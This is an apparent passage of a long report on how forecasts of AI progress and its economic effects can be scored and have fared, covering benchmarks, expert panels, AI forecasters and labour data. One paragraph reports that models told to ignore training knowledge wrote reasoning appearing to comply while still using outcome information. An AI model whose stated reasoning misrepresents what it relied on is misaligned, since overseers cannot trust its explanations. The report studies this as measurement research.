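The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and luck on those questions cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 80,000, of which only about 800 concern events with a probability below 1%. A tournament that asked only about such rare events would need just those 800.

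Large overestimates of rare events are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 independent events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because correct forecasts would give that result only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% of the time. Confirming a probability of one in a million, however, would take millions of cases. And a forecaster who was well calibrated on 800 rare accidents and coups might still be poor at forecasting AI.

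Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, sees probabilities as one tool alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good defense of asking for numbers, but people can be held accountable this way only on questions that resolve. The Persuasion Tournament tracked forecasters' accuracy on such questions, and the results didn't support any one view about 2100 over another.

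Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog AI Snake Oil, answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander also argued that policies should work reasonably well even if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a political position, and it doesn't make a low estimate of the risk any better supported than a high one.

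Another reader noticed that "AI without safety work" isn't a realistic baseline for these numbers, because AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. Climate scientists, by contrast, can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. A probability of extinction is hard to use in policy if nobody knows how much safety work it assumes.

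Policymakers can also ask for something other than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says subjective expert judgment may be the best evidence available but recommends expressing uncertainty about catastrophe in other ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, since a forecaster can build a record on those, but they worry that the milestones mean little. For example, they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, because the question defined this by performance on graduate exams, but they didn't think the forecast mattered much for policy.

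They also wrote in 2024 that anyone who had to use the tournament's estimates should give more weight to the superforecasters' than to the AI experts', because past research had found that specialists forecast worse. The scores published later don't support that for AI, where the average probability the experts gave to what happened was more than twice the superforecasters'.

### Paying people to predict each other

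Some researchers have looked for ways to reward good long-range forecasts before the outcome is known. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters are rewarded more the closer they come to the forecasts of a separate panel of skilled people. If the panel is trying to forecast accurately, and a forecaster has no better way to guess its answer, the forecaster's best strategy is to try to forecast accurately too.

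*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews studies in which people predicted other forecasters' answers. In one experiment, people whose pay depended on predicting superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than people who only reported their own judgment. Compared with people whose pay depended on the real outcomes, they were slightly but not significantly less accurate, spent as much time, and consulted as many sources. In another study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths.

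Reciprocal scoring seems to get people to make an effort, but it doesn't correct an error that both panels share. In 2022, someone paid to match the superforecasters' forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad should have answered 2.3%, even if they privately believed the chance was 50%. They would have been paid less for answering 50%, although it was a much better forecast.

Published results make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants can start from the Persuasion Tournament's medians and adjust them a little, since others will probably do the same. Estimates could then converge without any new evidence about the risk.

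The tournament shows how hard reciprocal scores are to interpret. Participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Perhaps they were better judges in general and the risks are low, or perhaps they just knew what the other participants thought. Outcomes could distinguish these explanations, but reciprocal scoring is meant for cases where there are no outcomes yet.

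### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, some of the best short-run forecasters were AI systems. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which are generated automatically from statistics such as share prices and economic series, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The top one, from the British startup Cassi, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

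The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and extrapolates how they would have done on newer questions. This extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking up data. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market, because the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but copying would be a serious problem for long-range questions, which often have no good market price to copy.

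Metaculus runs a more direct test, where ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The table, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, shows the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with 0 meaning a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
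| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the professionals and the bots is tiny, but one season isn't enough to show that they are equally accurate. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the professionals could still have a noticeable advantage. Four professionals each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so adding many weak forecasters to the average didn't help here.

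In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Cup's questions cover about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Before the result, Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in *Telling the Future* that such tournaments were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. He had also changed his mind since 2025 and had come to think that AI was close to the best human forecasters.

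All these results are for short horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at another AI company, Mantic, told a reporter that humans are probably still better at forecasting several years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, though improving. Cassi disagrees, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions. Those sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

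Human and AI forecasters both seem to be bad at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. Some experts see the repeated underestimates since 2022 as one big correlated error that may not continue. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from a base rate and adjusts it slightly, works badly in this field. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster just raises all its AI estimates without working out what that assumption implies.

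Cheap AI forecasts could still make some of the missing tests possible. A panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI system costs a few dollars and takes a few minutes. Researchers could therefore collect AI forecasts on thousands of rare events. Answering Narayanan and Kapoor's objection requires forecasts on that scale, and no human panel has time to make them.

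### Models that know only the past

AI might also let researchers avoid the long wait for outcomes. A model trained only on data from 1930 or earlier could forecast events in 1955, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately.

Telling a modern model to ignore information from its training data doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. On questions about events before the end of their training data, the models wrote reasoning that seemed to follow the instruction, but their accuracy still reflected information about the outcomes. Reading the reasoning was therefore not a reliable way to detect whether a model had used that information.

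The alternative is to train a model only on old text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, did this with a series of recent cutoff dates. They describe the resulting accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events were. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931.

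They then measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. They plan to measure how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons. The surprise measurement isn't yet a forecasting score, because unfamiliar words, as well as unlikely events, can make a description surprising. A proper test would collect probability forecasts from the model and compare them with a benchmark such as the base rate.

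Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Texts with mislabelled dates and modern introductions to old books can cause more damage, because they may contain the answers to the forecasting questions. A small leak matters most on the long-range questions researchers want to ask, where a forecaster without later knowledge would do only slightly better than the base rate.

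Question writers also know what happened. Someone in 2026 writing questions for a 1930 model will naturally think of nuclear weapons, computers and antibiotics, and asking about them gives the model a hint. Researchers could avoid this by taking questions from documents of the time, such as predictions people were already arguing about in 1930. But they would still have only one twentieth century to test on, and a single event such as the Second World War affects thousands of the answers.

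## Forecasts of AI capabilities scored against outcomes

Many forecasts about AI made since late 2024 have already reached their target dates, so anyone can score them without waiting decades or training a model on old books. Most cover only a year or two, but they include numbers and dates, which most old technology predictions lacked. In several cases, different groups answered the same question.

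### An expert panel overtaken by events

The most detailed record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

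| Measure | Survey date | Median expert's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of mathematical problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030, and 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of AI forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, joined the panel that August. He forecast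 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

The coding result is uncertain because the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached its score five years earlier than the median expert had expected. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck can easily move a score by 12 percentage points. The reader added that earlier models had each solved one problem and that together they had solved three. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time. Both scores are far above the 14% forecast for 2026.

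The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar median forecasts for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, with more than seven months of 2026 left. The medians will be close only if progress stops near that level, which hardly anyone expected.

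*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey's widely reported 23% figure is the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress. Murphy and colleagues had reported it as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030, and contrasted it with company leaders who expected human-level or better AI by 2026–2029. But someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that a majority will. The institute has since corrected the wording.

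### A mathematical breakthrough 28 years early

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

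A median of 2054 still allows some chance of a solution before then. To compare the researchers' forecast with others, suppose that each forecaster thought the chance of a solution was the same every year. The table shows what this assumption implies for the period up to September 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: 50% by 2054 | December 2024 | 4% |
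| Median LEAP expert: 60% by 2040 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 6% |
| Todd: 7% by December 2027 | 2025 | 3% |

The forecasts gave the actual outcome about the same probability, although they sound very different. If the forecasters expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which seems likely, the implied figures are even lower. LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy, because it counted AI that "substantially" helped to solve a problem. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave a probability above 81%, and a quarter gave one below 30%. Even 81% by 2040 implies only about a 10% chance in the first year.

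Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". One bold success is weak evidence of Schmidt's judgment without a list of his other predictions.

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. An earlier survey in the same series asked 352 of them to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events six years later and judged the overall pace they had predicted "just right".

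### *AI 2027* at about three-quarters speed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The scenario makes dozens of concrete claims about the months before then, which the project can use to compare the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

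In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The estimate depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%. The revision included new data, but it also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of those was the scenario's clearest overestimate. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best model scored 74.5%.

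The scenario correctly predicted that AI agents would appear in 2025 but struggle to get widespread use, and that coding agents would improve quickly. It was wrong that China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026. It also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, which the forecasters call their biggest error.

The group's Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. If the pace stays constant, a fairly large disagreement about it therefore changes the date by less than a year.

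AI progress that is somewhat behind the scenario isn't much of a failure by the team's own standards. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to the team's most likely single year, and that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. One of Lifland's models in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. An update a month later gave a median of 2029 and a range from 2026 to 2052. The scenario is easier to test than these forecasts because almost any outcome fits ranges that wide.

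So far, though, events have tested only the less surprising part of the *AI 2027* scenario. The grades cover 2025 and the first half of 2026, when the scenario mostly has AI getting better at coding. Its distinctive claim is that automated coding will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year, and nobody can grade that yet. The test results may also make the scenario look more accurate than it is, because Naam finds the same gap between tests and real work when he compares company data with the scenario's projections.

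### Two ways to grade company leaders

Graded strictly by date, the leaders of AI companies have a bad record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September. Only one came true, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that was a bet by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company. The misses include all three settled forecasts by company leaders:

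- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The Ledger grades this by employment, and the number of US radiologists grew 17% from 2014 to 2023. Employment is a fair test of the career advice but a poor one of whether AI could read scans better than a radiologist.

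Whether Altman's forecast counts as a miss also depends on the grader. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that coding AIs would function "more like employees" in 2025, and they graded that passage as fairly accurate. The two claims are quite similar, and both are vague enough that an honest grader could judge either one right or wrong.

Todd grades forecasts by how far off their timing was. He finds that anyone who assumed that what leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected progress to be slower than it was, though the experts were somewhat closer. By this measure, the leaders made the smallest errors, even though they kept missing their dates.

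Both grades can be right, because they matter to different decisions. A company that fired its programmers in September 2025 because of Amodei's forecast would have made a mistake, no matter when AI later wrote 90% of code. Someone deciding in 2025 whether to prepare for capable coding agents would have done better to listen to Amodei than to the median expert. The share of code AI writes may also be a poor measure of what either of them cares about. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that in autumn 2025 AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's code, yet employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40%.

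Todd's rule about six-month promises is hard to apply to longer ones because it can be read in two ways. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. If leaders are typically up to a year late, that means early 2028 at the latest. If they typically take up to three times as long as they say, it means as late as the end of 2030. Redwood's author gave Anthropic's forecast only about a 6% chance of coming true on time but thought such AI was more likely than not within ten years, so this disagreement is also largely about the length of the delay.

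Grading by delay also needs a limit, because otherwise no prediction can fail. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many that missed by more than any reasonable limit would allow. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 61 years later they still couldn't. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that there would be humanlike computers by around 2010. These were leading AI researchers, and for decades they expected progress too soon. The archive includes only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists fail, but it does show that forecasts of fast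 progress aren't always nearly right.

### Forecasters who were not too slow

Even in the recent period, underestimating AI wasn't universal. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

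| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model had by then raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%, and the organizers updated the survey's figures several weeks after it opened. Still, the group's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026.

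The respondents predicted OpenAI's risk ratings less accurately than AI test scores. They gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity, AI autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, respectively. All three ratings rose, which gives the respondents a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but many respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

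Some individual optimists made forecasts that were far too high. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Forecasters may have relied too much on base rates, which would fit the mathematics forecasts well. People had solved one Millennium Prize problem in about 26 years, a rate of roughly 4% a year. The forecasts above imply a probability of 3% to 6% for the period up to the solution, and in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave 5% for the whole year. The match doesn't prove that anyone used this base rate. Human mathematicians were a poor reference class for AI systems that were improving by the month.

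Todd blames his errors partly on the trend he chose. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends. The LEAP forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a rough test of whether others did the same. If the best model starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and the time horizon doubles every 196 days, METR's average since 2019, it reaches 3.7 hours by the end of the year. With the trend since 2023 it reaches 5.8 hours, and with the trend since 2024 it reaches almost 11. These doubling times are for 50% reliability, so they may not apply exactly here. The panel's medians of 3 to 3.5 hours are slightly below the result from the slowest trend, while Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to the result from the trend since 2023.

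But expecting the old trend to return can't fully explain the experts' forecasts. The median expert also thought that AI would not reach eight hours at 80% reliability until 2030. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which METR's oldest trend would complete in August 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, far longer than any METR had measured. Either many experts expected a sharp slowdown, or they gave a date that felt sensible and didn't check it against their short-term forecast.

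Todd's other explanation is that he misread benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so near the top of a test it is better to use the odds, p/(1 − p) for a score p, than the logarithm of the score. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Nine more months at that rate gives 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%, while a straight line through the same two scores gives only 70%.

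The strength of this argument for using odds depends on the starting point. If the forecaster starts from o3's 24%, the odds only doubled during 2025, and the same method gives 55%. The method can also overshoot. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench scores to climb quickly because benchmarks usually do so in the middle of their range, and their forecasts were too high. Misreading the curve probably explains part of the FrontierMath error, but it can't explain the Millennium Prize forecasts, which didn't involve a percentage score.

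The remaining possibility is that forecasters made one mistake and it showed up everywhere, because better models raise many scores at once, as they did in the 2022 tournament. If n forecast errors each have a correlation of ρ with every other, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Take 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9

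If the errors on 20 questions have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with one another, the questions carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, as with the 50 states in one election, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. A long list of underestimates is therefore much weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks. If 20 outcomes were independent, the chance that all of them would exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's medians would be about one in a million. If the errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is one in 21.

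Correlation between questions can explain why forecasters miss many of them at the same time, but it is a weaker explanation for successive misses. Forecasters who have just seen AI beat expectations can raise their next forecast, which should then be as likely to be too high as too low. But superforecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, in LEAP's 2025 surveys and on the Millennium Prize question in summer 2026. Three misses in a row in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and the periods aren't fully separate, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters persistently underestimate AI.

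The panel updated its views only slowly. Participants rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small increases may be reasonable, since better test scores don't necessarily mean a larger effect on society.

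### Have the best forecasters earned trust for 2035?

The forecasters who scored best in 2025 and 2026 had mostly expected fast AI progress beforehand. They may have better judgment than the others, or their view may just have happened to fit those years. Someone equally optimistic about AI in 1965 would have been wrong for the next two decades.

Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups forecast the 2025 results about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't favor either view of the long run, as was also true for extinction risk in the 2022 tournament. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those tests have to do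 with replacing human workers.

Correctly identifying what drives progress doesn't guarantee an accurate date either. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report correctly predicted that growing compute would produce rapid progress, but it put the most likely period for human-level AI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that as about twenty years too late. This judgment rests on newer forecasts, since human-level AI by Cotra's standard hasn't arrived. The newer forecasts also change a lot. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. He was responding to new evidence, as a forecaster should, but a plan for 2035 shouldn't rely heavily on a date that can shift by more than a year in that time.

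For distant dates, it also matters whether forecasters know how uncertain they are. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI, including how well it would do in a programming contest by 2027. Optimists and skeptics were both overconfident. Their ranges for the contest were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

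A record of correctly predicting both fast and slow developments would be better evidence of skill. Someone who predicted both the jump in FrontierMath scores and the disappointing gains on SWE-bench would deserve more credit than someone who forecast high scores on both. LEAP could eventually help identify such people, because the same panelists answer questions on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify those who were most accurate on questions like the coding benchmark and examine their beliefs about other topics.

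Forecasters may not yet have been tested on what matters for 2035. Suppose one forecaster expects the current trend to last until 2035, and another expects it to last until about 2028, when companies can no longer keep increasing their spending so quickly. Both would have made the same forecasts for 2025 and 2026, so they would have the same score today. At the doubling times in METR's data, their forecasts for 2035 could differ by a factor of thousands.

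## Forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy

Knowing exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2035 wouldn't be enough to forecast how many people will have jobs. A self-driving taxi doesn't replace drivers in a city that bans it, or in one where drivers are cheaper. If AI lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, firms might employ half as many accountants, or cut their prices and find twice as many clients. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists bottlenecks and the share of the economy that can use AI among the factors that affect how much AI raises productivity.

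A forecast of jobs therefore depends more on the assumption that policy won't change than a forecast of test scores does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey in which economists expected the US labor force participation rate to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% by 2030 if AI progress is very rapid. This rate is the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one. The economists also expected a retraining program to raise participation by 1 percentage point and a universal basic income to lower it by 2. The 3-point difference between those two policies is almost as large as the 3.5-point drop expected from very rapid AI progress.

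### The first results

Few forecasts of economic effects have reached their target dates. The first three rows of the table come from Todd's review, and the last compares a January 2026 forecast by CBO (2026) with the November figure that HRD America reported. Annualised revenue is revenue over a short recent period, scaled up to a full year.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
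| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| US unemployment rate | CBO: 4.6% in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.0% in November 2026 |

*AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the pace of AI progress but underestimated the leading company's revenue, which was about 70% higher than in the scenario. Todd, by contrast, now thinks his median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 could be too high.

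Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy. CBO's budget figures imply a US GDP of about $32 trillion, so $100 billion in revenue is equal to roughly 0.3% of GDP, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad. Companies may buy AI to try it out, or to replace other software, without producing more.

The forecast for use at work was only 1.7 percentage points too low, but actual use was more than 40% higher than forecast. The effect on output is uncertain. If AI saved a fifth of the time on 5.7% of all work, and workers used all of that time to produce more, output would rise by about 1.1%. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Either AI saves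 less time than in this example, or firms haven't turned much of the saved time into output.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and they were right. But AI has already affected other parts of the economy. Carollo and colleagues report a surge of investment in data centers and higher prices for memory chips and software, which together were enough to raise overall inflation.

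Totals can also hide effects on small groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the survey above, cites a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI. If these workers made up 1.5% of all employment, this fall would reduce total employment by only 0.2%. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it.

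Low unemployment doesn't settle the question either, because unemployment can stay low without much hiring if few people join the labor force. CBO had expected weak labor force growth because of lower immigration, but it had also expected US payrolls to grow by an average of 78,000 a month in the quarter that included November, when they fell by 6,000. Unemployment was 4.0%, which is 0.6 points below CBO's forecast but just inside the 3.9% to 5.4% range to which CBO assigned a two-thirds chance in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026).

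### "47% of jobs at risk"

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation and counted those above 70% as high risk. They set no firm date but suggested it might happen within a decade or two. They were estimating what computers could do, and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would cut. Many people nevertheless read the 47% as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

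Read as a forecast of job losses, the 47% figure has done badly so far. Total US employment grew by 10.9% from 2015 to 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). But even on that reading, the expected loss is less than 47% of jobs. If each job in that 47% had a 70% chance of disappearing, it would be 0.7 × 47% ≈ 33%. The later deadline, two decades from 2013, is 2033, so it hasn't passed.

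Total employment doesn't test Frey and Osborne's claim, because it stays the same if software replaces a bank clerk who then becomes a nurse. A better test would be whether employers automated the jobs that Frey and Osborne considered most at risk, but someone would have to decide how much automation counts. They would also have to separate jobs that computers can't do from jobs that computers could do but nobody has yet paid to automate.

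The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now rates occupations by their exposure to AI in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. BLS warns that exposure is not a forecast of employment, wages or adoption. The underlying studies treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, so they miss cases where one remaining task requires a person. The theoretical studies also assume AI no better than it was in mid-2023. Exposure ratings are useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but a forecast also needs a date and an estimate of how many employers will adopt AI by then.

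### Hinton's advice on radiologists

Unlike Frey and Osborne's estimate, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists had a deadline, and the AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss because their number kept growing. That growth doesn't show that AI had no effect on radiologists' work. The number of radiologists a country needs depends on

number of scans × radiologist time per scan

If AI cuts the time per scan by 30%, a 43% rise in the number of scans would leave hospitals needing as many radiologists as before, because 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Doctors may order more scans because AI makes them cheaper or faster. The number of radiologists might also have grown faster without AI, and no one can tell from the headcount whether it would have.

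Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists may take much longer to test than his prediction. Someone who entered medical school in 2016 would have started work as a radiologist around 2025 and might retire in the 2050s. The Ledger also cites a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% from 2023 to 2055, and presents it as a measurement. But the projection is another long-range forecast, so it can't show that an earlier one was wrong.

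### AI in CBO's economic forecast

CBO assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out* (Bove, 2026) reports that this will make output 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

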